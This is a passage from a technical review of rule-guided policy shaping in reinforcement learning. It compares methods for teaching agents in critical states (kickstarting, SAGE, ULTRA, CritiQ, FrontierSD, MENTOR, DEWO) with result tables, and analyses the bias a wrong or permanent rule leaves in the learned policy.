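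The methods ranked slightly differently on speed and reliability. In a larger test on the 5×5 grid, the agent solved the task in 29 of 30 runs with the potential, 26 with the mask and 21 without advice, although a difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. The benefit of shaping also depended on the learning algorithm. With Q-learning, the potential lowered the score on the 5×5 grid from 0.26 to 0.13, while the mask raised it to 0.38.

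An older comparison also found that human feedback helped less when it was added to the reward. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, had people approve or disapprove of an agent's actions, trained a model to predict this feedback, and gave the predictions to the same learner in four ways. The two methods that changed only the choice of action did best on both tasks, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole. Adding the predicted approval to the reward made no significant difference in the pole task, even at the best of several weights.

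Knox and Stone concluded that advice works better the more directly it affects the choice of action. Their learner picked actions by estimated value, so it had no policy to which they could apply a loss like the one in RGPS. In a policy gradient method, the rule term is nearly as direct as a filter, since it changes the action probabilities without waiting for a reward.

### Five ways to use a working controller

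Many machines already have a controller that works but could be better. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared five ways of using one while an agent learns. Every agent used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as valve settings, and every method got the same number of tuning trials. The methods were:

- IBRL, or imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning, in which a critic picks whichever of the controller's and the policy's actions it rates higher.
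- Gradual handover, in which the controller starts each episode and the policy takes over, earlier and earlier as training goes on.
- Single handover, in which the controller acts for the first part of training and the policy for the rest.
- Residual SAC, which adds a limited correction to the controller's action.
- EDGE, the new method in the paper, which chooses between the two actions at random. It favours the one with the higher estimated value and marks down estimates on which several critics disagree.

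The four tasks were to fly an aircraft in a circle, control the water levels in connected tanks, heat a glass furnace and make a simulated cheetah run. The table gives the average return of the middle half of the runs after a million steps, with 100 runs per method, or 50 for the cheetah. The first row instead gives a plain average over 16 to 20 runs.

| Method | Aircraft | Cheetah | Furnace | Tanks |
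|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 4,766 | 291 | 4,315 | 246 |
| SAC without a controller | −6,099 | 666.9 | 5,406 | 243.1 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 813.5 | 5,413 | 239.4 |
| Gradual handover | 9,291 | 817.5 | 5,405 | 239.0 |
| Single handover | 9,651 | 773.5 | 5,409 | 237.2 |
| Residual SAC | 3,211 | 738.8 | 5,424 | 250.4 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 751.2 | 5,416 | 242.7 |

No method did best on every task. Single handover did best with the aircraft and worst with the tanks. Among the guided methods, Residual SAC did best with the tanks and worst with the aircraft. Guidance mattered most for the aircraft, where a crash ends the episode and the unguided agent scored very poorly. Four of the methods scored about twice as much there as the controller that guided them. With the furnace, the best guided method was only 0.3% ahead of the unguided agent. According to Berthelot and colleagues' figures,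 all the guided methods and the unguided agent beat the controller on the furnace, although they write that no guided method did.

They explain the uneven results by three failure modes:

1. **A blind spot in the critic.** While IBRL's critic prefers the controller's action in some state, the agent never executes its own action there. The critic gets no new evidence about that action, yet the policy trains on the critic's ratings. This should do most harm when the controller is close to the best that learning can achieve. IBRL did end slightly below the unguided agent with the tanks ($p=0.031$), but not with the furnace, so the evidence is thin.
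2. **A correction that is too small.** Residual SAC can't move far from the controller's action, so a bad controller holds it back, as happened with the aircraft. With the tanks, the same limit helped. The controller was already good, and the agent matched it from the first evaluation.
3. **Poor early data.** After a single handover, the policy has to learn from whatever the controller did at the start. In a shorter test with a badly tuned aircraft controller, this method's return fell to −6,590. EDGE, which keeps consulting the controller, did better, but at −4,745 it was hardly a success.

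The evidence for the second failure mode is by far the strongest, with a gap of about 6,000 points over 100 runs. Berthelot and colleagues use all three failure modes to build a guide for choosing a method, based on how good the controller is, whether episodes can end in failure and what disturbances to expect. They derived the guide from the same four tasks, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

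The length of the test can also affect the ranking. After 300,000 steps with the aircraft, EDGE had reached 6,230. A variant that always took the action with the higher estimated value, much as IBRL does, had reached 2,293. But after a million steps, IBRL itself was slightly ahead of EDGE.

### Guidance in a few states

In the CybORG and aircraft experiments, the agent could draw on its teacher in any state. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) is closer to RGPS because its method, SAGE, queries a vision-language model only when the policy's entropy is high, meaning that the policy spreads its probability over several actions. The agent executes the suggested action, and SAGE adds $-\log\pi_\theta$ of that action to the loss. In six small puzzle and navigation tasks, the agent received this guidance on 1.2% to 13.3% of the training steps.

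The results were mixed. In a card-matching task, SAGE reached the maximum score of 1, compared with 0.007 for PPO alone and 0.037 for an agent that used the same vision-language model to define extra rewards. A third method, which labelled every state with the model's advice, scored 0.993, so SAGE did as well with advice on only 13.3% of the steps. But in a task with lava to avoid, SAGE scored 0.688 and PPO alone scored 0.945. Each figure is an average over just three runs.

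Bonetta and colleagues also replaced the vision-language model with a rule-based program that always gives good advice. With this teacher, SAGE did better than PPO in five tasks and equally well in the lava task. When they removed the loss and only had the agent follow the advice, it scored about zero or less in all six. This test exaggerates the loss's importance, because SAGE leaves the teacher's steps out of the policy gradient, so without the loss the policy learns nothing directly from them.

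Guidance also raised final performance in some tasks, unlike in CybORG. After five million steps, PPO alone still scored close to zero in three of the six tasks, while SAGE with the rule-based teacher scored at or near the maximum in those three. This is probably because PPO alone hardly ever found the reward in these tasks, whereas CybORG's frequent feedback lets an unguided agent eventually reach a level similar to a guided agent's, even if it takes thousands more episodes.

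An agent must learn from the reward as well as from its teacher to outperform that teacher. Schmitt and colleagues compared their kickstarted students with a network of the same design that learned only from the teachers' action probabilities. The kickstarted students did much better, and their lead grew during training.

### A direct test of RGPS

Among these comparisons, the CybORG result is the best evidence that a policy can learn quickly from a loss like the rule term. But that loss was applied in every state and came from a trained teacher, so the students were copying a complete policy. Much of their early gain may have come from ordinary decisions that no RGPS rule would cover. The controller study has no KL method, and all five of its methods let the controller act during training. SAGE limits its loss to a few states, but it chooses the ones where the policy is uncertain instead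 of those where the decision matters. It also executes the advice, which RGPS never does.

A direct comparison would need a task with a few decisive choices that an unguided agent rarely gets right, such as a small strategy game in which certain units need certain buildings. The experimenters would first train one strong teacher and record which action it prefers in each state. A human expert would then write conditions for the critical states. All guided agents would get their advice from the same teacher, and would differ only in how they receive it and in which states:

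| | Critical states | Equally many random states | Every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | RGPS | Tests the expert's choice of states | The loss used in CybORG |
| Mask | Forces only the decisive choices | Tests the expert's choice of states | The teacher plays the whole game |
| Bonus | Pays for the decisive choices | Tests the expert's choice of states | The bonus used in CybORG |

An unguided agent brings the total to ten groups. If the loss worked as well in random states as in critical ones, the expert's conditions would add nothing. If applying it only in critical states worked nearly as well as applying it in every state, a few rules could replace a complete teacher, which is the main promise of RGPS.

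Each group should get the same number of tuning trials, because the best weight for a loss applied in a few states is probably not the best one for a loss applied in all of them. The guidance should stop halfway through training, so that the second half shows what the agents have retained. The main measure has to be the win rate against a fixed set of opponents, not how often the agents follow the advice. Han and colleagues used RGPS on an agent that had already learned from human matches, so a second round of comparisons should start from a network trained by imitation.

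The number of runs matters as much as the design. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 63 runs per group, or 630 for all ten groups. That would be impractical with week-long StarCraft II runs, but it is realistic for a small task. Berthelot and colleagues completed well over a thousand final runs in only about 51 GPU-hours. Tuning the methods beforehand took about 550 more GPU-hours.

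## Which states to teach, and who should choose them

RGPS assumes that a person can identify the states worth teaching and that teaching only those states is enough. Researchers disagree about both assumptions. Some let a program pick the states from the agent's own record, and many of the methods described so far teach in every state.

### Measuring how critical a state is

A simple measure is the gap between the values of the best and worst actions:

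$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

Torrey and Taylor used this gap in 2013 for a teacher who can give only a limited amount of advice and advises the student only where the gap exceeds a threshold. Shen and colleagues instead measure how much the expected result varies across the actions that the policy itself would take. SAGE uses the policy's entropy, since high entropy may mean that the agent needs help. One could also use the best action's advantage, $\max_a Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which is how much the agent would gain by always choosing the best action in that state.

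These measures disagree badly. Take three states in which one of two actions is worth 0.5 more than the other, and a fourth in which both are equally good:

| State | Probability of the better action | Best minus worst | Standard deviation under the policy | Entropy | Best action's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent almost always right | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| Agent undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
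| Agent almost always wrong | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Both actions equally good | – | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

An RGPS expert writes rules for states like the one in the third row. Entropy and the standard deviation are close to zero in that state because the agent nearly always does the same thing. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a hard decision from a choice between two equally good options. The gap between the best and worst actions is large in the third row, but it is just as large in the first, where the agent needs no help. In StarCraft II it would be large almost everywhere, since nearly every position allows some disastrous order, such as sending all the workers to attack.

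Only the last column ranks the states by how much a correction would help. But a program has to estimate its values from matches in which the agent hardly ever takes the right action. By the time the estimates are reliable, the agent may well have learned the action from reward. A well-trained teacher could supply the values, but anyone who already had one for StarCraft II would have little need for rules.

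### What people know that the record lacks

The best argument for letting people choose the critical states is that they can do so without estimating $Q$ and before the agent has reached those states. For example, a StarCraft II player can say that the response to Mutalisks matters before any agent in the league has built one. The automatic methods below all work from states that the agent has already reached.

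StateMask, a 2023 method, shows how the agent's record can mislead. It trains a second network that can replace the agent's action with a random one at any step. The network learns to do this as often as possible without changing the agent's performance, and the states where it leaves the agent's action alone count as critical. This is a sensible way to find where a successful agent earns its reward, but it can miss states where the agent always fails. Suppose an agent always trains Zerglings against Mutalisks and always loses. A random order loses too, so the network can replace the agent's action without changing the result, and the state doesn't count as critical.

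Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such networks are unreliable and take a lot of computation to train, so they use a language model instead. Their method, ULTRA, converts episodes played by a partly trained agent into text and gives them to GPT-4o, along with the task's goal and the conditions that end an episode. GPT-4o marks the critical steps, explains each choice and suggests better actions. ULTRA stores these suggestions in a table for further training. When the agent reaches a state in the table, it executes the suggested action (ULTRA-A), receives an extra reward from the language model (ULTRA-R), or does both (ULTRA-RA).

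Tan and colleagues tested this on Pong, a simple video game of table tennis, and on three simulated walking robots. RICE, one of the methods they compared it with, finds critical states with a mask network and starts some training episodes there. These are the average returns:

| Method | Pong | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.3 | 3,572 | 3,640 | 5,865 |
| RICE | 0.3 | 3,756 | 3,722 | 5,932 |
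| ULTRA-A | 0.4 | 3,842 | 3,804 | 6,024 |
| ULTRA-R | 0.5 | 3,891 | 3,957 | 6,102 |
| ULTRA-RA | 0.8 | 3,987 | 4,206 | 6,250 |

The full method beat PPO by 7–16% on the robots and by much more in Pong, but most of the gain may come from the advice rather than the choice of states. To test the choice separately, Tan and colleagues had the language model assign rewards in states picked by StateMask. The return fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in Pong and from 3,891 to 3,802 in Hopper. The standard deviations were about 0.1 and 70, so this is only weak evidence that the language model chose better states. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors might show a clearer advantage.

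ULTRA has not been compared with a person choosing critical states. Its human baseline is a hand-designed reward from earlier work. Tan and colleagues argue that human help becomes impractical as the number of possible actions grows. This is a good objection to having people correct an agent step by step, but not to having them write a condition once. Large games are a bigger problem for a table of individual states. The same position hardly ever occurs twice in StarCraft II, so the program would need a way to decide which new positions are similar enough to use the stored advice.

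### When the student sees less than the teacher

A program has a clearer advantage over people when the states to avoid depend on what the student can't see. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*, trained a robot to find an object in one of three drawers. The teacher knows which drawer holds the object and opens it immediately, while the student has to search.

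Suppose the student queries the teacher for the correct action at the start of every episode, as DAGGER would. The teacher names each of the three drawers about equally often, although the situation looks the same to the student each time. The policy that best fits these answers gives each drawer a probability of one third. More queries only add more conflicting labels, so the student keeps choosing at random instead of searching the drawers systematically.

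CritiQ, one of two methods that Kim and colleagues propose, queries the teacher only in states that the student reaches but the teacher has not visited. For example, the student may open an empty drawer, which the teacher never does because it always opens the right one. A second network learns to distinguish the student's trajectories from the teacher's, and the program queries the teacher when this network's score for a state falls below a threshold. Kim and colleagues use "critical" differently from an RGPS expert, calling these states critical because the teacher's data do not cover them, regardless of how much the decision matters.

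In simulation, CritiQ found the object in 78% of episodes, while DAGGER failed completely. On a real robot, CritiQ succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts (66%). Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the simulation and the real drawers, but it could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the real-robot result runs from about 35% to 90%.

Their other method did even better, finding the object every time on the real robot. It trains the student from reward and uses the teacher only to choose the states in which episodes start. CritiQ depends on its second network, whose mistakes early in training put unsuitable examples into the student's data. An RGPS rule avoids the conflicting labels more simply, if its condition uses only what the agent can observe.

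### Why a fixed list falls behind

Experts also miss things. TStarBot-X's rules, for example, have gaps on scouting and flying an Overseer, which strong players do out of habit and so can easily leave off a list.

The list also stays the same while the agent improves. Keeping rules the agent has already learned does little harm, since their effect on training fades. But once the agent has learned to build a Lair, it may start losing matches for some other reason, and somebody has to watch those matches to write a new rule.

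Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this work for language-model agents in *Pushing the Error Frontier*. Their method, FrontierSD, is the closest so far to an RGPS that chooses its own states and writes its own rules. It trains Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on tasks such as finding and buying a product in a simulated online shop. These agents often do the early steps well and then get stuck. FrontierSD starts teaching at the *error frontier*, the point that separates the steps an agent has mastered from those it hasn't.

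### How FrontierSD finds and teaches a state

In each round of training, the model attempts 16 tasks eight times each, without any help. The program then processes every attempt in four steps:

1. **Find uncertain decisions.** It computes the entropy of the model's action at each decision and keeps the five decisions with the highest entropy.
2. **Take a vote.** At each of these five, the model produces eight new responses, which the program does not execute. If $n_{\text{orig}}$ of them repeat the original action and $n_{\text{alt}}$ choose the most popular alternative, the decision gets a score of $(n_{\text{alt}}-n_{\text{orig}})/8$. Teaching starts at the decision with the highest positive score, as long as at least three responses chose the alternative.
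3. **Write a rule.** The same model looks back at the attempt, including up to four decisions from the chosen point onwards and the final outcome. It then writes a short rule, such as to check the requested colour before choosing a product option.
4. **Teach.** The program computes the model's probabilities for its original responses with the rule in the input and again without it. The model with the rule is the teacher, and a forward KL pulls the model without the rule towards it.

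Suppose the agent picked a red shirt. Two of the eight new responses pick red again, five pick blue, and one is unusable. The score is $(5-2)/8=0.375$, and this decision becomes the starting point unless one of the other four decisions scores higher. If no decision qualifies, the attempt gets no extra teaching, but the model still learns from its reward.

With teaching from decision $f$ to decision $e$, and $N$ recorded decisions in total, the loss for one attempt is

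$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=f}^{e}w_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,\text{rule})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big).$$

The weight $w_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the rule changes the agent's action probabilities, relative to the strongest effect in the first three decisions taught. Teaching stops after two consecutive decisions with a weight below 0.1, so a rule about colours is no longer taught once the agent has moved on to the checkout.

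Like RGPS, FrontierSD applies a forward KL in a few states and relies on the reward in the others. An RGPS rule applies in every match that meets its condition, whereas a FrontierSD rule applies only to the attempt the model wrote it for. The teacher is also limited by how well the model understands its own rule. To get useful rules at all, Hu and colleagues first trained the models on examples written by GLM-5.3, another language model.

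### What FrontierSD achieved

The trained agents had to work without rules in the tests. These are the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter model, in percent. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, WebShop is the online shop, MiniHack is a dungeon game, and ScienceWorld involves simple scientific experiments:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | MiniHack | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
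| Reward alone | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.1 | 41.4 |
| Reward, with self-distillation throughout | 68.8 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 41.9 |
| OCSD, an earlier distillation method | 82.8 | 73.7 | 81.0 | 36.7 |
| FrontierSD | 93.6 | 78.0 | 88.0 | 45.3 |

FrontierSD also solved 91.8% of 134 household tasks it had not trained on. Another earlier method, SDAR, scored slightly higher in ScienceWorld, at 46.4%. With the smaller model, FrontierSD reached 72.1% in ALFWorld and 65.8% in WebShop, compared with 46.6% and 48.4% for training on reward alone.

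The second row of the table is evidence against teaching everywhere, since distilling throughout the attempt barely helped in two environments and lowered success in MiniHack by 22 percentage points. But the rows differ in more than where the teaching happens. Hu and colleagues took the other methods' ALFWorld and WebShop results from an earlier paper, and those methods did not start from a model trained on GLM-5.3's examples.

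The variants of FrontierSD itself are easier to compare. The table shows the smaller model's success rate on all ALFWorld tasks, old and new, and its score out of 100 in WebShop:

| Variant | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Language model names the starting point | 68.7 | 75.2 |
| Start at the highest entropy | 67.1 | 75.3 |
| Start at the first decision | 66.8 | 68.1 |
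| Start at a random decision | 63.5 | 66.7 |
| Every taught decision has a weight of 1 | 65.8 | 77.2 |
| No distillation | 59.5 | 70.8 |

In WebShop, teaching at a random decision or from the beginning was worse than no teaching. In ALFWorld, even teaching from a random starting point was better than no teaching, so how much a bad choice hurts depends on the task. The vote improved on plain entropy by only about two points in each environment. Hu and colleagues measured the variation between repeated tests of a trained model, not between training runs, so this difference could be due to chance.

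In the last row, the smaller model solved 59.5% of the ALFWorld tasks without any distillation. Reward alone reached 46.6% in the main comparison, even though its tasks were somewhat easier. Much of FrontierSD's lead over ordinary reward training there must therefore come from the different starting model or other settings.

It is still unclear how long the teaching should continue, because none of the variants teaches to the end of the attempt while keeping everything else the same. Raising the weight of the KL term from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered WebShop success from 65.8% to 59.4%, which fits the earlier argument for a small rule weight.

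The idea that an attempt goes wrong at one particular place has little direct support. Hu and colleagues restarted 15 failed attempts at household tasks from several points and let an untrained model continue 16 times from each. They used half of the continuations to locate the steepest fall in the success rate and the other half to measure its size. The average fall was 5.8 percentage points, with an interval from −8.3 to 20.8, which includes zero. Some failures probably build up over many small mistakes, in which case no single state is worth teaching a rule for.

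There is better evidence that the states worth teaching change during training. In seven of the eight combinations of model and environment, the starting point moved later in the failed attempts. In six, the program also found fewer attempts that needed teaching. For the larger model in WebShop, the share fell from about 75% to 34%. A person would have to revise the list throughout training to keep up with such changes.

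But FrontierSD would not help with the Lair. If an agent trains Zerglings with a probability of 0.999, the entropy is so low that the decision is unlikely to make the top five. Even if it did, the chance that at least three of eight new responses would choose something else is about one in 18 million. A project could use both experts and a program, because people are better at finding actions an agent almost never takes and programs are better at finding states where its choices vary. Experts would write rules before training, and the program would search the lost matches for further candidates.

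### Expert help at a few words

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, also rely on entropy, but they bring in an outside expert, a stronger language model. Their method, MENTOR, helps a weaker model solve mathematics problems during training. In some of the attempts, the program draws each word from a mixture of the two models:

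$$\pi_{\text{mix}}=(1-w)\,\pi_\theta+w\,\pi_{\text{expert}},\qquad w=\min(1,H/\gamma).$$

$H$ is the weaker model's entropy at that word, and $\gamma$ is a threshold set from the entropies in the batch. The expert has the most influence where the weaker model is uncertain. The attempts then enter the usual reinforcement learning loss, which has no KL term to the expert. The program ignores guided attempts that score below the unguided average.

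Jiang and colleagues compared this with LUFFY, which trains on the expert's full solutions, and QuestA, which gives the model the first half of a solution as a hint. These are average scores over nine benchmarks:

| Model | Reward alone | LUFFY | QuestA | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 20.6 | 21.5 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 31.0 | 31.1 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
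| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42.8 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

After training on full solutions, the model used the expert's "okay" and "wait" far too often, though it also adopted more useful words such as "verify". With MENTOR, it mostly adopted the useful words.

This supports limited guidance, but MENTOR's expert also responds to what the weaker model has just written, while LUFFY and QuestA use solutions that the expert wrote alone. As with DAGGER, help in the student's own states may be more useful than help in the expert's. Jiang and colleagues' results don't separate this possible benefit from the benefit of guiding fewer words.

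Like selecting states by entropy, MENTOR does little to correct a model that is confidently wrong. With a threshold of 0.7, an expert that gives the right word a probability of 0.9 raises its chance from 50% to about 90% when the model is undecided between two words, but only from 0.1% to 1.1% when the model has almost ruled the right word out.

### Help only after failure

The choice of what to teach can also depend on the learner's results. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) give a language model a written hint only if all of its unaided attempts at a problem fail. They also offer a lemma that this selective guidance improves the model at least as much per update as giving hints every time.

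The proof of the lemma is wrong. Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving a problem unaided, $k$ the number of attempts, and $\tilde A$ the average advantage of the hinted answers when at least one unaided attempt has succeeded. By the paper's own formulas, with a learning rate of $\eta$, selective guidance minus constant guidance comes to

$$-\eta\sum_{\text{problems}}p\,\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]\,\tilde A.$$

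If hints still help on problems the model can sometimes solve, $\tilde A$ is positive and constant guidance does better. The lemma holds only if hints do more harm than good on those problems. The published proof derives a different expression for the difference, which is also negative or zero and so again contradicts the conclusion.

The experiment is a better argument than the lemma. These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for a model with 7 billion parameters:

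| When the model gets a hint | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 49.3 |
| When all unaided attempts fail | 51.0 |
| When fewer than a quarter succeed | 50.5 |
| Always | 41.0 |

Constant hints were much worse than none, and raised the model's score only slightly from the 38.4 it had before training. Nath and colleagues explain that too much guidance keeps the model from learning to reason for itself. It practises with hints in its input but is tested without them. A KL term applied in every state would not have this problem, because the student acts without seeing the advice. The result is therefore stronger evidence about hints in the input than about how many states a loss should cover.

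### Guidance while the agent acts

The largest difference between selective and continuous guidance comes from a robotics experiment of September 2026, but there the guidance works during use and not during training. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization*, trained robot hands with a model that predicts both the next actions and what the camera will see. Their method, DEWO, can make two action predictions, an ordinary one and one conditioned on success, and push the action further in the direction of success:

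$$f=f_{\text{ordinary}}+g\,w\,\big(f_{\text{success}}-f_{\text{ordinary}}\big).$$

Here $w$ sets the strength and $g$ is either 0 or 1. A separate part of the network estimates the robot's progress, and the program sets $g$ to 1 only when progress stalls. Zhan and colleagues tested the same trained model with three settings on two simulated tasks, with 150 attempts each:

| Guidance | Watering a plant | Folding glasses |
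|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Only when progress stalls | 90.7% | 77.3% |
| Continuous | 78.0% | 52.0% |

Selective guidance gained only six more successes per task than no guidance, which could be chance. The harm from continuous guidance is much clearer, with 19 and 38 fewer successes than selective guidance. A push towards success evidently disturbs a movement that is already going well. Continuous guidance resembles a filter that overrides a good policy, and RGPS never intervenes in this way.

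DEWO also selects states for training, which bears more directly on RGPS. In simulation, the program works backwards through a failed attempt, restoring earlier situations and trying up to ten new continuations from each. A turning point is the last situation from which at least one continuation succeeds before a situation from which none does. The model then trains on the successful and failed continuations from the turning point. With equal amounts of data, success rates were 90.7% for the plant and 77.3% for the glasses, compared with 89.3% and 74.0% when the model trained on complete attempts. The differences are only two and five successes in 150, too small to show much about whether selecting states helps.

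Restarting from earlier situations measures the consequences of a decision more directly than entropy does, but it can take 200 extra attempts for each failure. It also works only if the agent sometimes finds the right action. If an agent has one chance to morph a Lair and takes it with a probability of 0.001, ten continuations include the Lair only about 1% of the time. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that ten failures don't prove that a situation is hopeless. On physical robots, where nobody can restore a scene exactly, they have people review the failed attempts and choose the candidate moments.

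These experiments don't show that teaching in every state is a mistake in general. Kickstarting does it successfully, with teachers that perform well throughout the task and see no more than their students do. Teaching in only a few selected states is safer when the teacher is reliable only in those states, as with an expert who has six rules.

### Loosening the KL penalty instead

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) proposes the opposite, guiding the agent less in critical states. Language models are usually penalised for moving away from their pre-trained version. This penalty protects what the model already does well, but it also makes it harder for the model to change in the few places where it has to.

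They studied a small language model, GPT-2 with 85 million parameters, that adds numbers by writing out the steps. They first trained it on numbers of up to $N$ digits, then trained it on longer numbers with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct sums. The model's worst mistakes came where it had to process the extra digit and tended to treat the number as a shorter one. Whenever it got one of these *critical tokens* wrong, the final answer was wrong too. The pre-trained model was also less certain at these points than elsewhere.

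Vassoyan and colleagues therefore weight the penalty at each token by the pre-trained model's certainty:

$$\hat J(s)^{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(a\mid s)},\qquad \hat J(s)=\frac{H_{\max}-H(\pi_{\text{pre}}(\cdot\mid s))}{H_{\max}}.$$

The certainty $\hat J$ is 1 when the pre-trained model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it gives every token equal probability. For the model trained on up to seven digits, certainty at critical tokens was about 0.13 below the average at other tokens. If certainty at the other tokens is close to 1, an exponent of $\beta=10$ reduces the penalty at critical tokens to about a quarter of its full value and leaves the penalty at the rest nearly unchanged.

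On eight-digit numbers, the model with the weighted penalty clearly outperformed the one with the ordinary penalty. It learned the right choice at critical tokens and kept it, while the other model repeatedly fell back towards its initial probabilities. The gain held over a wide range of exponents. But the evidence comes from one small model on one artificial task, and Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting doesn't help when a pre-trained model is confident and wrong. They also found that models trained on longer numbers started out better but then stopped improving. Those models' remaining mistakes, such as copying a digit twice, were less tied to particular decisions, so any method based on critical states would have less to correct.

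RGPS adds a KL term in the same states where Vassoyan and colleagues weaken one, but the two approaches are consistent because the terms pull the policy towards different targets. Theirs pulls it towards the pre-trained model, which has never seen an eight-digit sum, so staying close to that model preserves the gap in its knowledge. The RGPS term pulls the policy towards an expert's rule, which contains the missing knowledge. It makes sense to weaken the first pull and add the second in states where the rule supplies knowledge that the pre-trained model lacks.

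In TStarBot-X, the imitating network plays the part of the pre-trained model. In the earlier example, it gave the Lair a probability of 0.05 and the rule gave it 1, and equal weights on the two KL terms led to a compromise of 0.525. Cutting the weight on the imitating network to a quarter in that state raises the compromise to

$$\frac{0.25\times0.05+1}{0.25+1}=0.81,$$

without any increase in the rule weight. If no rule exists for a state, weakening the penalty still helps, because it leaves the reward free to find the answer, if only slowly.

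Entropy would be a poor signal for when to reduce the distillation term in StarCraft II. An imitating network that trains Zerglings with a probability of 0.999 has very low entropy, so Vassoyan and colleagues' formula would keep nearly the full penalty. The expert's condition is a better signal because it identifies the state regardless of the network's entropy. A program that already checks this condition for the rule term can use it to reduce the distillation term at the same step.

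## What happens when the rule is wrong or is withdrawn

Han and colleagues concede that their rules "might not be optimal" but expect the policy gradient to improve the policy from there. Whether it can depends on the weight of the rule term and on whether that term is ever removed.

### The bias of a permanent rule

The earlier example of a bad Lair rule, with two actions and a loss of 0.3, is one case of a general formula. If the rule's action lowers the expected result by $\Delta$ and the rule weight stays at $\lambda$, the policy settles at taking that action with probability

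$$p=\min\!\left(1,\frac{\lambda}{\Delta}\right).$$

If following a bad rule lowers the return by 0.5 and the divergence loss has a weight of 0.1, the agent keeps following the rule 20% of the time, however long it trains. At a weight of 0.5 or more, it always follows the rule. The policy gradient therefore only partly corrects a wrong rule, and doesn't correct it at all if the rule is only mildly wrong.

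The damage is limited, though, because the average loss, $p\Delta$, is the smaller of $\lambda$ and $\Delta$. With a weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, even a disastrous rule causes an average loss of at most 0.1 per decision, or five percentage points of win rate.

This limit applies at each step where the rule is active, and the reductions in return can add up. Suppose the condition holds until the agent obeys, and obeying at any step lowers the return by 0.5. At the last step the agent obeys with probability 0.2, so waiting for that step lowers the return by 0.1 on average. One step earlier, obeying is only 0.4 worse than waiting, so the agent obeys with probability $0.1/0.4=0.25$. Each further step back lowers the difference by another 0.1. If the condition can hold for five steps, the agent always obeys at the first one. If a rule can stay active for 50 steps, the agent could learn to disobey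 only if the weight were below 0.01.

The order of the KL divergence also matters. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) gives the best trade-off between reward and penalty for both orders. The table applies these formulas with a weight of 0.1. The reverse KL needs a softened teacher, which here gives 0.99 to the rule's action and 0.01 to the other:

| Loss from the rule's action | Probability with forward KL, one-hot | Average loss | Probability with reverse KL, softened | Average loss |
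|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With a loss of 0.5, the agent follows the bad rule twice as often under the reverse KL as under the forward KL. A forward KL to the same softened teacher still gives 0.20, so softening the target does not cause the difference. The reverse KL is better only when the rule is badly wrong, because under it the probability of following the rule falls exponentially with the loss. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that the forward KL also clearly outperformed the reverse in practice, when the target was a rough heuristic derived from a language model's own policy.

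The bias also appears beyond two-action examples. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a KL penalty on a language model's whole policy, in either direction, keeps the best achievable probability of a correct answer strictly below one. *I-SDPO* (2026) derives a "bias floor" that remains as long as the teacher makes errors and its weight is above zero. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forward KL can lower a student's reward even when the teacher is stronger, for instance because the teacher favors steps that it can complete but the student cannot. It also gives a two-state example in which adding an ordinary reward term does not guarantee an improvement. Han and colleagues' expectation therefore does not hold in general.

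RGPS limits the bias to a small part of the state space, namely the critical states and any states the network treats like them, whereas a KL term to a complete teacher introduces bias wherever that teacher is wrong.

### Letting the weight decay

The policy keeps what it learned from the rule after the rule term is switched off. If a wrong rule has made the better action very rare, the agent must again discover a rare action from reward. With a weight of $\lambda=1$ and a loss of $\Delta=0.2$, an undecided policy that trains with the rule for 100 units of time (as defined earlier) ends with a 0.6% probability of taking the better action. Training on reward alone then takes about 420 units to bring that probability back to one half. In general, undoing the rule takes roughly $(\lambda-\Delta)/\Delta$ times as long as the rule was active.

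Label smoothing prevents most of this delay. With a target of 0.9 instead of 1, the policy settles at following the rule 88% of the time. The reward then takes only about 28 units to undo this habit, no matter how long the rule was active.

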